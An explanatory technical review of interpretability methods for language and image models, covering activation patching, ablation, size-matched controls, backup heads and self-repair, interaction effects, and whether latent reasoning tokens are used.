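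A researcher can calculate the MDE from a small pilot run before running a larger one. In one of Reblitz-Richardson's experiments, swapping activations between pairs of requests had erratic effects on refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. Calculations from the saved data showed that no feasible number of pairs would resolve the comparison. The model already refused 83 to 100 percent of the harmful requests, so the refusal rate had almost no room to rise. The same swap clearly affected the model's moral judgements, so the intervention worked. The remedy was to test changes that should reduce refusal.

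The MDE is a poor way to compare two effects. In a similar experiment on OLMo-3, the MDE was 0.0238, so effects of 0.025 and 0.022 would fall on opposite sides of it despite being almost equal. Reblitz-Richardson first compared effects this way with 11 pairs of requests, then revised the conclusion after using 23 pairs and comparing the effects directly.

A confidence interval shows what a null result rules out. Eftekharizadeh copied the states of whole components from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. On a scale where changing the cue scores 1, the part of the effect that depended on which option the cue named was −0.0009, with an interval from −0.020 to 0.011. The result therefore allows an effect up to about 2 percent as large as that of changing the cue.

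### A worked checklist

Suppose a researcher suspects that a chat model adapts its answers to the user's age through one direction in layer 10. Each of 400 health questions has two versions, one from a child and one from a doctor. The outcome is the reading level of the model's answer, in school years. The researcher copies the activation's component along this direction from the doctor's run into the child's run. The reading level rises by 0.05 years on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.25.

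| Stage | Result | What the researcher may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Null effect alone | 0.05 years (−0.15 to 0.25) | This particular swap had little average effect. |
| Size of the change | 0.1 standard deviations | The swap did not test ordinary variation, so the null effect is uninformative about use. |
| New direction | 1.5 standard deviations, same null effect | A change of ordinary size along the new direction had little average effect. |
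| Total effect | 4 years | The user's identity affects the answer, but perhaps by another route. |
| Validation probes | Completeness 0.92, selectivity 0.88; a probe in layer 20 also finds "doctor" | The edit changed what probes decode and mostly preserved the other properties tested. The model may rely on something else. |
| Dose-response test | No effect at 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 standard deviations | There is no sign of a threshold within this range. |
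| Positive control | The test detects an edit known to add 0.4 years in 98 of 100 repeats | The test can find an effect one tenth the size of the total. |
| Minimum detectable effect | 0.28 years | The test would probably find an average effect of 7 percent of the total. |

The reading level varies between repeated answers because the model samples its words at random. The researcher therefore also compares the spread of the individual effects with the spread of the differences between pairs of unedited answers to the same question. Both have a standard deviation of 2 years, so there is no sign that large opposite effects cancel out across questions.

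The researcher can now conclude that, on questions like these, replacing this component of layer 10 with its value from the doctor's run raises the average reading level by at most about 0.25 years, or 6 percent of the total effect. Showing that the model doesn't use the user's age would require much more evidence, because the model could represent age along another direction, at another position or in another layer.

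## What goes wrong when an intervention is too strong?

When a null effect may only mean that the mediator barely changed, researchers can try changing it more, but a large change can alter the output for reasons unrelated to what the mediator normally does. It may damage other processing, push activations out of distribution (into a state unlike any that the network produces in ordinary use), or affect the output through a route that the network does not normally use.

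In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) edited Qwen2.5-7B while it solved mathematics problems in eleven languages, to test whether weakening the directions that distinguish languages would improve its reasoning. The unedited model answered 62.80 percent of the problems correctly, and 99.82 percent of its responses were in the language of the problem. Editing ten directions at half strength raised accuracy to 65.75 percent, but only 80.58 percent of responses were still in the right language. The share of responses that were both correct and in the right language fell from 62.62 to 53.82 percent. Editing a single direction at full strength raised this share slightly above the unedited model's, to 64.22 percent, so the number of directions edited seems to have done more harm than the strength of the edit.

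### Activations that never occur naturally

Even swapping in a value of ordinary size can take an activation out of distribution. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with activations that fill a circle. If the circle has a radius of 1 and is centred on zero, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre. Each coordinate is within its usual range, but the two values never occur together. The same can happen with almost any distribution shape except a box aligned with the axes.

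Grant and colleagues also measured this divergence for three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and distributed alignment search. With all three, the edited activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differ from each other.

This divergence can be harmless if the next layer's weights multiply the unnatural part of an edit by zero, because that part then cannot affect the output. It can also be misleading, as in a small constructed network that assigns an input to class A if any of three units is active. One class-A input activates the first unit, another activates the second, and class-B inputs activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to the activations of two class-B inputs makes the network classify both as A. For one of them, the edit activates the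 first unit, as a real class-A input might. For the other, it activates only the third unit, which no natural input activates. Judging only by the outputs, both edits seem to have worked in the same way.

Grant and colleagues suggest moving such an activation back to the nearest mixture of natural class-A activations, which removes the effect here. But the nearest mixture is the average of the two A activations, and the network doesn't classify that as A either. The correction can therefore itself produce a null effect.

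An unnatural edit can also have an effect that appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context value to the same network. When the edit activates the third unit, the network predicts A if the context value is below 0.75 and C if it is higher. Without the edit, the equations give C only above 1.25. A researcher who tested only contexts below 0.75 would miss this change. Nobody can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing several and reporting how far the edited activations diverge from natural ones.

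Grant and colleagues also propose reducing the divergence by adding a penalty to distributed alignment search, which normally learns which subspace to swap from the model's outputs alone. The penalty increases with the distance between the edited activation and an average of natural activations that have the intended values. For example, an activation edited to produce "plural, past tense" should resemble activations from real plural sentences in the past tense. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without reducing accuracy.

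On synthetic data, training with a version of the penalty alone reduced the distance between edited and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99 percent in both cases. The resulting subspaces also worked better on classes left out of training. But the penalty does not distinguish harmful from harmless divergence, and a smaller divergence can still activate an unused route.

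### The dispute over subspace patching

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) had already shown how patching part of an activation can open such a route. Its simplest example is a network with three hidden units, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and an output y = 2h₂ + h₃. The output always equals the input, which reaches it through h₃. Unit h₁ is disconnected, meaning its value never affects the output. Unit h₂ is dormant, meaning it is always zero but would change the output if it took any other value.

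The table shows what happens when a researcher patches activations from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

| What the researcher patches | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Both h₁ and h₂ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Only the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch makes the network behave as if x were 5, although neither h₁ nor h₂ normally transmits x to the output. The difference between the runs lies in h₁, but the patch spreads it over both units and gives h₂ a value of 2, which it never has naturally. Patching the full values of both units changes the activation more but has no effect on the output, because h₂ stays at zero.

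Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small when it completed sentences about John and Mary. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction that encodes which name comes first, and patched it between prompts with the names in opposite orders. They did this in the MLP of layer 8 (counting from 0), which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and in the residual stream after that layer. The MLP has 3,072 hidden values but writes only 768 numbers to the stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation are disconnected from its output.

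In the table, a reduction of 100 percent removes the model's preference for the correct name, and a larger one reverses it.

| Patch | MLP: reduction in logit difference | MLP: answers changed | Stream: reduction in logit difference | Stream: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
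| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the residual stream, the "disconnected" part of the direction is the part that the name-mover heads do not read. In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself, and patching the whole activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an illusion and the residual stream result a success.

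Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard these effects as facts about how networks distribute information across units, and argue that the test for illusions also rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, removing the disconnected part of the h₃ direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this shorter vector moves the output from 1 to 1.8, a change only 20 percent as large as the original effect.

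This objection depends on the length of the vector. Patching normally uses a direction of length 1, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length moves the output all the way to 5. But the misleading direction also passes the test after rescaling, because a network with a single output has only one direction that matters. The test therefore cannot separate good from bad directions in this network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the hidden units makes the misleading direction the one that transmits the input.

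Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. Patching the MLP direction changed only 4.2 percent of answers, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Logit differences, however, can shift by half without changing an answer. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components contribute to the same answer, and that three with effects of this size would change it. Both groups find that the residual stream encodes the order of the names much more clearly than the MLP does.

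The comparison with the whole MLP activation is the more persuasive evidence because it doesn't depend on how one removes the disconnected part. It suggests that the MLP contributes little to this distinction in ordinary use, even though editing one direction can make it contribute. The MLP might still contain two representations of name order that normally cancel out, which Makelov and colleagues consider possible but unlikely.

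### Size-matched controls

If any edit of the same size would change the output as much, the effect says little about what the mediator encodes. A size-matched control tests this:

1. Calculate the edit, Δ = new activation − original activation.
2. Create a control edit of the same length, by scaling a random direction or by shuffling the entries of Δ.
3. Add the control edit to the original activation, at the same layer and position and for the same input.
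4. Repeat this with many control edits, and compare their effects with that of the real one.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this test to a direction that affects whether a model declines to answer. Random directions of the same length produced no systematic change, although the researchers ran this control only once. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) is stricter. It compares each real edit with 32 random edits and one taken from the wrong operation, all exactly the same length when stored as 16-bit numbers. Four further runs write back the original activation or add nothing, to check that the patching code has no effect of its own. For edits that remove learned features, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds random features to the control set until removing them would take away about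 as much of the activation as the real edit does, which matching the number of features would not guarantee.

There are several ways to match the size of two edits, and the choice can change how they compare. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, edited the same group of autoencoder features in two ways, once with the autoencoder's own coefficients and once with coefficients from another method. They then rescaled the second edit to match the first. In a Llama model, the first edit switched the preferred verb form on 175 of 304 inputs. When the two edits had the same total length, the second failed on 11 of those inputs and succeeded on one other. When both changed the next-word probabilities by the same amount, they switched the verb form on the same inputs.

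On a smaller test of gendered pronouns, matching the length separately at each word gave the closest agreement, so no definition was best on every test. Another drawback of matching the change in output is that it partly equalises the effect the researcher wants to compare.

### Ablation in an image classifier

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) examines a common way of ranking a network's parts. MambaVision classifies images with attention blocks and with Mamba blocks, which process the image patches in sequence. Kousar and Zia replaced each block's output with its average over 256 images and measured the loss of accuracy on 50,000 images. As controls, they shuffled the entries of each edit in ten different ways.

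In the smallest model, which has 12 such blocks, removing one block lowered accuracy by 0.08 to 1.13 percentage points. The largest loss came from the first attention block of the third stage, so a standard analysis would rank it as the most important. But the shuffled edits lowered accuracy by 1.29 points, slightly more than the real one. Kousar and Zia define the content effect as the loss from the real edit minus the loss from the shuffled ones. This effect averaged −0.016 points over all 12 blocks, with a 90 percent interval from −0.044 to 0.016.

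The losses mostly reflect how sensitive the network is at each position. At one attention block, an edit about 0.19 times the size of the residual stream caused a loss of roughly 0.6 points, whether the edit was real or shuffled. Edits of similar size at one Mamba block caused a loss of roughly 0.1 points.

The same test can detect content effects. In two image classifiers without Mamba blocks, real ablation was worse than shuffled ablation by up to 4.2 points (DeiT-Small) and 1.0 point (Swin-T). Removing a block also lowers accuracy more in these networks, by an average of 2.10 points in DeiT-Small and 1.66 in Swin-T, compared with 0.34 in MambaVision. To account for this difference, Kousar and Zia divided the typical content effect by the typical loss, after correcting for noise. The resulting ratio was 0.20 for the smallest MambaVision model, 0.24 for Swin-T and 0.91 for DeiT-Small. MambaVision's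 content effects are therefore small partly because removing any one block does little damage.

The blocks still matter in groups. Removing all six attention blocks lowered accuracy by 20.58 points, while shuffled edits that preserved the alignment between the blocks' changes lowered it by 7.81. So a small content effect for one block is poor evidence that its computations are useless.

Shuffling can itself create unnatural activations, because it may move large values into entries that are normally small. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, shuffled edits caused a 10.1-point drop, compared with 1.4 points for the real edit. Kousar and Zia repeated the MambaVision test by randomly reversing the signs of entries, which keeps each entry's size, and found nearly the same average content effect, −0.005 points. They also found that a single random control can be misleading. In the first block of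 Swin-T, one shuffle gave a content effect of 1.65 points, but the average over ten shuffles was 0.32.

### Adjusting for how far a feature moved

When controls differ in size, researchers can try to correct for this statistically. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoencoder features that predict wrong answers also influence the answers of two Gemma 3 models. They edited selected and random features at the words of multiple-choice questions and their options, then measured the change in the gap between the correct answer's logit and the highest wrong-answer logit.

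The selected features changed this gap by 0.187 on average and the random ones by 0.146, a difference of 0.041 (95 percent interval 0.014 to 0.067). Nourbakhsh and colleagues then adjusted for how far each edit moved the feature, how many words the edit covered, and several other properties of the feature and question. The difference fell to 0.021 (−0.006 to 0.048). For edits to the answer options alone, the adjusted difference was still clearly above zero, at 0.049 (0.014 to 0.084).

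Larger edits to the selected features cannot explain the fall, because the random features typically moved further (14.19 standard deviations, compared with 11.49). Adjusting for size should therefore have favoured the selected features, so other adjustments must have outweighed it. The measure of size also leaves out the length of the direction that each feature adds to the activation, so two edits of the same measured size could change the activation by different amounts.

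### What the four outcomes support

| | The output changes | The output does not change |
|---|---|---|
| **Small change in the mediator** | Good evidence that the output depends on the mediator near its original value, if the edited activation is natural and size-matched controls have less effect. | Weak evidence of any kind. The test rules out only a steep dependence over a short range. |
| **Large change in the mediator** | Evidence that this part can affect the output. Showing that the network normally uses it also requires natural replacement values and size-matched controls. | Evidence that the output does not depend on the changed property over the tested range, if the edit did change that property and the test could detect an effect. |

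Harsh replacements therefore have opposite consequences for positive and null results. The landmark neuron has a value of 11 for the Colosseum, which mean ablation changes by 1 and zero ablation changes by 11. With the same detection limit, a null effect under zero ablation rules out average slopes 11 times smaller than a null effect under mean ablation does.

Setting the activation to zero removes the information about the landmark and may also disrupt later processing. If the output changes, the researcher cannot tell which caused it. But if the output stays the same, neither had a detectable effect. A null effect under this harsh but uninformative replacement can therefore be stronger evidence than a null effect under a mild one. The same reasoning applies to latent tokens.

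The exception is an output that responds only to a narrow range of values. Suppose the output changes only when the neuron's value is between 8.5 and 9.5. Replacing 11 with zero then has no effect, but replacing it with 9, its value for the Louvre, does. To rule this out, a researcher has to test values the neuron naturally takes on several inputs as well as the harsh replacement.

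## Why can an important component show no effect even after a large change?

A null effect is informative only if the mediator changed enough, but a large change does not guarantee that the null effect is informative, because the output can stay the same even when the network uses the component. Another part of the network may take over the component's function, or may already have been performing it. The next step of the computation may barely respond over the range tested. The component may also affect the output in two ways that cancel out.

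### Backup heads in GPT-2

The best-known example comes from the John and Mary task, which researchers call indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop; John gave a drink to". The model assigns "Mary" a higher logit than "John" in 99.3 percent of such sentences, and the average difference is 3.56.

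Wang and colleagues traced this preference to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice. Others, called S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject), use this to reduce the attention later heads give to "John". Three name mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output, while two negative name mover heads lower its score.

Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to make sure they had missed no others. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent. They searched again for heads that affected the output directly and found eight "backup name movers" that now supplied the name. In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, while the rest attended to other words or copied both names.

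An important component can show no effect when a backup compensates for its loss. Suppose that in a very small network the main component outputs a = 3, the backup outputs b = max(0, 3 − a), and y = a + b. Setting a to 0 raises b from 0 to 3, so y stays at 3. Setting b to 0 has no effect either, because it is already 0. Only setting both to 0 reduces y to 0, so a researcher who tests them one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

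*Conditional Co-Ablation* measures how GPT-2's backup heads take over when the name movers are removed. Removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers while freezing the backups at their outputs from the intact model lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Ablating both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

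The same study proves that a dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact network. The two can have the same activation and slope, and zero effect when ablated, and differ only once the main component is removed.

### Do backups switch on?

Wang and colleagues suspected that backups result from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They measured how much each layer's output directly raised the logit of the most likely next word, and how much that logit fell when they ablated the layer. They expected the fall to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation also deprives later layers of the output. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller.

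In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 increased the contribution of those in layer 20. Some later MLPs also lowered the logit less than they normally did. McGrath and colleagues named this self-repair after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads. The compensation was usually only partial.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several families of models when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary training text. The amount varied widely between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. Part of the self-repair came from normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. If removing a head's output makes the stream smaller, normalisation enlarges everything that remains. Small sets of MLP neurons also contributed.

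Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on in response to damage. They studied four models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each, one or two "core" neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed these neurons in steps and expressed each new value v as a dose:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

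Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's values on the original statement and on its opposite, and Δ is the value on the opposite statement minus the value on the original. A dose of 1 corresponds to the original value, and a dose of −1 to the value on the opposite statement.

The earlier landmark neuron had a value of 11 for the Colosseum and 9 for the Louvre, so the formula gives λ = v − 10. Copying the value from the Louvre gives a dose of −1, mean ablation gives 0 and zero ablation gives −10. With the usual ablation methods, therefore, the researcher does not choose the dose, and it differs from prompt to prompt.

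A component that switches on would contribute nothing new until the damage reached some level. Ahmad and colleagues instead found that contributions changed along a straight line between doses of 1 and −1:

contribution = constant + γλ

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later neurons and directions, and 68 had a slope γ clearly different from zero. They call the 52 with negative slopes counterweights, because these push against the core neurons' signal in the intact model and push less as that signal weakens. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at doses in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91.

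Ahmad and colleagues could test ten heads in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit. Seven followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights. The evidence from the larger models covers only one type of question. Ahmad and colleagues also chose components for their link to words for truth and falsity, so the share of counterweights may differ elsewhere.

A counterweight, like a backup, can hide a component's effect. If y = a + b and b = −0.8a, reducing a from 5 to 0 lowers y by only 1, because b rises by 4. Testing changes of several sizes helps distinguish the two, because only a backup's response has a threshold.

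### Several components that are each sufficient

Redundancy can hide an effect even if no other component responds to the ablation. Suppose y = max(a, b), and a and b are both 1. Setting either one to 0 leaves y at 1 without changing the other. Philosophers call this overdetermination. They use "preemption" for cases in which one cause stops another from acting, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) classifies backup heads as an example. The paper also argues that redundancy is very common in neural networks, since researchers can often remove many of the weights with little loss of performance.

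Wang and colleagues found such redundancy among the MLPs of GPT-2 small. Removing any single MLP after the first layer left the model good at the indirect-object task, but removing all of them made it unable to do the task.

A milder case appears in experiments by Vaidyanathan and colleagues on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a later year. Ablating the layer 1 MLP lowered the score for later years by 0.374, and ablating the layer 2 MLP lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum of the two separate drops.

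### Saturation and cancellation

A function is saturated where its curve is nearly flat. If an attention head divides its attention between two words, the first word's share depends on the difference s between their scores:

share = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

Reducing s by 4 lowers the share from 0.99995 to 0.9975 when s starts at 10, but from 0.88 to 0.12 when s starts at 2.

Saturation is an even greater problem for attribution patching, which estimates effects from the slope at the original value. If s falls from 10 to −2, the share falls by 0.88, but the estimate from the slope at 10 is a fall of only 0.0005. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) found that attribution patching missed many important parts of attention heads in the model Pythia-12B, apparently because of saturation. The paper's correction calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses slopes only for the later steps.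 It takes less computation than two extra runs of the model.

A component's effects along two routes to the output can also cancel exactly, as in the earlier example with z = 2x and y = 3z − 6x. Path patching can reveal this by changing the signal along only one route.

Attribution patching can be inaccurate even when contributions only partly cancel. Suppose the direct contribution is 2 and the contribution through later layers is −1.8, so the true effect is 0.2. If the method overestimates the size of the second contribution by 10 percent, that contribution becomes −1.98 and the estimated effect is only 0.02. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by repeating the estimate once for each layer, each time ignoring effects that pass through that layer, and averaging the absolute values of the results. This requires one extra backward pass (the calculation that produces the slopes) per layer.

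### Noising and denoising measure different effects

Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain many of these failures by the interaction between a component and the rest of the network. Let x be the original prompt and x′ the changed one. The two directions of patching then measure:

- Noising effect = Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x′))
- Denoising effect = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x′, M(x′))
- Interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

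Both effects are positive when the component supports the original answer.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the noising effect the "natural indirect effect" and the denoising effect the "pure indirect effect". Pearl uses "natural indirect effect" differently, for the effect of changing the mediator while the input stays at its baseline. Because Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat the changed prompt x′ as the baseline, their "pure" effect is Pearl's natural indirect effect of going from x′ to x. Their "natural" effect, with its sign reversed, is Pearl's natural indirect effect of going from x to x′, which Vig and colleagues measured.

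The two effects can differ completely. In the table, m is the component and b is everything that bypasses it. Both equal 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the changed one.

| Output | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| m + b | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| min(m, b), which needs both | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| max(m, b), which needs only one | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A component can therefore be sufficient by itself and still show no effect when noised, or be indispensable and still show no effect when denoised. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves this more generally for circuits built from these three kinds of combination. Noising cannot find all the components when any one is enough, and denoising cannot find them all when every one is needed.

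Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for every head in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 indirect-object prompts. Each changed prompt had three unrelated names and so no repetition. These are some of the average effects on the logit difference:

| Head | Role | Noising | Denoising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | Name mover | 0.294 | 2.575 | −2.281 |
| Layer 9, head 6 | Name mover | −0.473 | 1.085 | −1.558 |
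| Layer 5, head 5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 1.082 | 0.020 | 1.062 |
| Layer 10, head 7 | Negative name mover | −1.249 | −1.614 | 0.365 |

The first name mover has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads but only the twelfth-largest noising effect. The second name mover even seems harmful if we look only at noising. Restoring the head in layer 5 alone has almost no effect, because the other heads that help detect the repetition still have their values from a prompt without repetition.

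Groups of heads also interact. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact, since ablating them alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is ablated, they push the model towards the wrong name, and ablating them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08.

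### Why the effects nearly added up for Vig and colleagues

The size of the interaction depends on how far the component moves, how far everything around it moves, and how sharply the outcome curves. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive an exact formula:

interaction = δ_M · H δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses the component, and H is the average matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. If later layers respond linearly, H is zero and the two changes do not interact, however large they are.

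In the simplest curved case, y = m · b, the interaction is the product of the two changes. Suppose m and b both fall from 1 to 0.9. Changing either one alone lowers y by 0.1, and changing both lowers it by 0.19, so the sum of the separate effects, 0.2, is close to the total. If both fall from 1 to 0 instead, changing either one alone lowers y by 1, and changing both also lowers it by 1, so the separate effects add up to twice the total.

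Swapping "she" for "he" resembles the first case. It changes the attention heads and the rest of the model only slightly, so the direct and indirect effects that Vig and colleagues measured nearly added up to the total effect.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the correlation between the noising and denoising rankings of heads varies widely across prompts and models. It was 0.996 on the singular-or-plural task but 0.603 on a gender-bias task from Vig and colleagues. On the indirect-object task with three unrelated names, it was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. On the task with years, it was 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

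Enlarging a change to make a null effect more informative also leaves more room for interaction, which makes patching in only one direction less reliable.

### What patching and ablation each measure

Patching and ablation can disagree even without interaction or self-repair. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a simplified network whose components each add a number to a score, with the sign of the score determining the answer. Let component i contribute cᵢ(x) on the input under study and cᵢ(x′) on the input that supplies the patch:

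- Patching changes the score by cᵢ(x′) − cᵢ(x).
- Ablation changes the score by −cᵢ(x).

Patching measures the contrast between two inputs, whereas ablation measures the component's level on one of them. Neither number limits the other.

Suppose two components each contribute −0.5 on x and 1 on x′, so the scores are −1 and 2. Patching either component into the run on x raises the score to 0.5 and reverses the answer. Ablating either one raises the score only to −0.5, so the answer stays the same. By contrast, patching a component that contributes −5 on both inputs has no effect, but ablating it raises the score by 5.

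Khemais also trained small transformers to look up values from a list, using two formats for the question. In one transformer, patching the first layer's MLP output between formats changed the answer in 17 of 20 test pairs. With that MLP ablated, the transformer still answered 57 percent of questions in the affected format correctly. The theorem assumes that removing one component leaves the others unchanged, which is often false in real networks. In Khemais's experiments, the simplified model predicted the effects of ablation less accurately when interactions were larger.

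### Remedies and their costs

Patching in both directions doubles the number of interventions and catches many of these failures, but a component can have no effect in either direction. Suppose a network needs A and B together, or C and D together:

y = max(min(A, B), min(C, D))

All four components equal 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the changed one. Noising A has no effect because C and D together still produce the behaviour. Denoising A has no effect either, because A needs B, which is still 0. But noising A and C together breaks the behaviour, and denoising A and B together restores it.

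Testing components in groups finds such cases, but there are too many groups to test them all. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 groups of three and about 2 × 10^43 subsets in total, so Wang and colleagues could test only a selection. They removed the same heads from their circuit and from the full model, then compared the remaining performance. Removing random subsets or groups of heads with the same role gave similar results in both. But a search that added heads one at a time to widen the gap found subsets for which the results differed by up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference.

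Prior knowledge can narrow the search. The method in *Conditional Co-Ablation* starts from a known set of main components and measures how much the effect of ablating each other component grows once that set is removed. For each prompt, it needs only two runs per candidate plus two shared runs. It scored 0.94 at identifying GPT-2's backup name movers, where chance is 0.5. The score fell to 0.40 when it started from other groups of three heads whose removal caused similar damage, so the method depends on knowing which components to remove first.

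For large models, even testing every component individually can take too much compute. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. They suggest using attribution patching to find the most likely candidates, then measuring the effects of those exactly. A researcher can then patch random subsets of the remaining components to estimate how large any missed effects could be. Random subsets are less useful for finding a particular redundant pair. If each subset contains 1 percent of the components, only about one subset in 10,000 contains both members of the pair.

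## Do models ignore their latent reasoning tokens?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Latent reasoning models replace some or all of this writing with latent tokens, which are continuous vectors that the model feeds back to itself. Several groups have overwritten these tokens, found that accuracy barely changed, and concluded that the models ignore them. The strength of that conclusion depends on how far the replacement vectors were from the originals and on what "ignore" means.

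### How latent tokens work

A language model ordinarily uses the final vector h at the current position to choose a token, then takes that token's embedding as its next input. In latent mode, the model does not choose a token and instead takes h itself as the next input, in some designs after a learned transformation. It usually does this for 5 to 12 steps, then returns to ordinary text.

Coconut, a method from 2024, starts from examples with written reasoning and replaces more and more of the written steps with latent tokens as training proceeds. CODI trains a model to compress its written reasoning into latent tokens. Other designs, including LVR, Monet, ILVR, LanteRn and Mirage, answer questions about images. Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, explain how most of these learn. Each training question comes with an intermediate image,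 often a crop of the region that contains the answer. An encoder turns this image into "oracle" tokens, and training reduces two errors together:

loss = error in predicting the next word + γ · distance between the model's latent tokens and the oracle tokens

The number γ sets the weight of the second error. In ordinary use the model gets no intermediate image, so it has to produce the tokens unaided.

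In mediation analysis terms, the question and image are the treatment, the latent tokens are the mediator, and the answer is the outcome. Much of the treatment's effect can bypass the latent tokens, because the model can still attend to the question and the whole image when it writes its answer.

### Tokens that hardly vary

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied causal mediation analysis to Monet, LVR and Mirage in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*. They first changed the entire input and compared the resulting latent tokens by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Tokens at the same position were very similar across questions, even across different kinds of task. The tokens also became more alike with each step. LVR's were nearly identical by the second step and Monet's by the fifth, while the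 vectors for written words stayed much more varied.

Next, Li and colleagues set all of Monet's latent tokens, at every position and for every question, to one shared vector. Accuracy rose from 82.7 to 83.3 percent on V\*, a test of finding small details in images. It fell from 71.1 to 70.1 percent on a second test and from 46.9 to 46.2 percent on a third.

How much this shows depends on where the shared vector lay. The distance between two vectors of equal length is

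distance = length · √(2 − 2 · cosine similarity)

Viveiros and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.91 between Monet's tokens for different questions. Two such tokens differ by about 42 percent of their length, and each differs from the average token by about 30 percent. If the shared vector was close to that average, replacing the tokens with it changed them less than swapping them between questions would have, but if it pointed in an unrelated direction, the tokens moved by more than their own length. Li and colleagues do not report how far the replacement moved the tokens, so this null effect could be weak or strong evidence.

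Small differences between highly similar tokens can still matter. Suppose every token is the sum of a shared part of length 10 and a perpendicular part of length 1, which points one way for "left" and the opposite way for "right". A "left" token and a "right" token then have a cosine similarity of (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.98, but a later layer that reads only the second part can tell them apart perfectly.

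Li and colleagues tried more replacements on Mirage, using a task in which the model plans a route around obstacles. The table shows the model's accuracy after each of its two training stages.

| Replacement | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 77.0% |
| One shared vector | 64.0% | 77.2% |
| Original tokens plus noise | 64.0% | 76.7% |
| Noise alone | 64.5% | 76.2% |
| Values close to zero | 65.0% | 35.5% |

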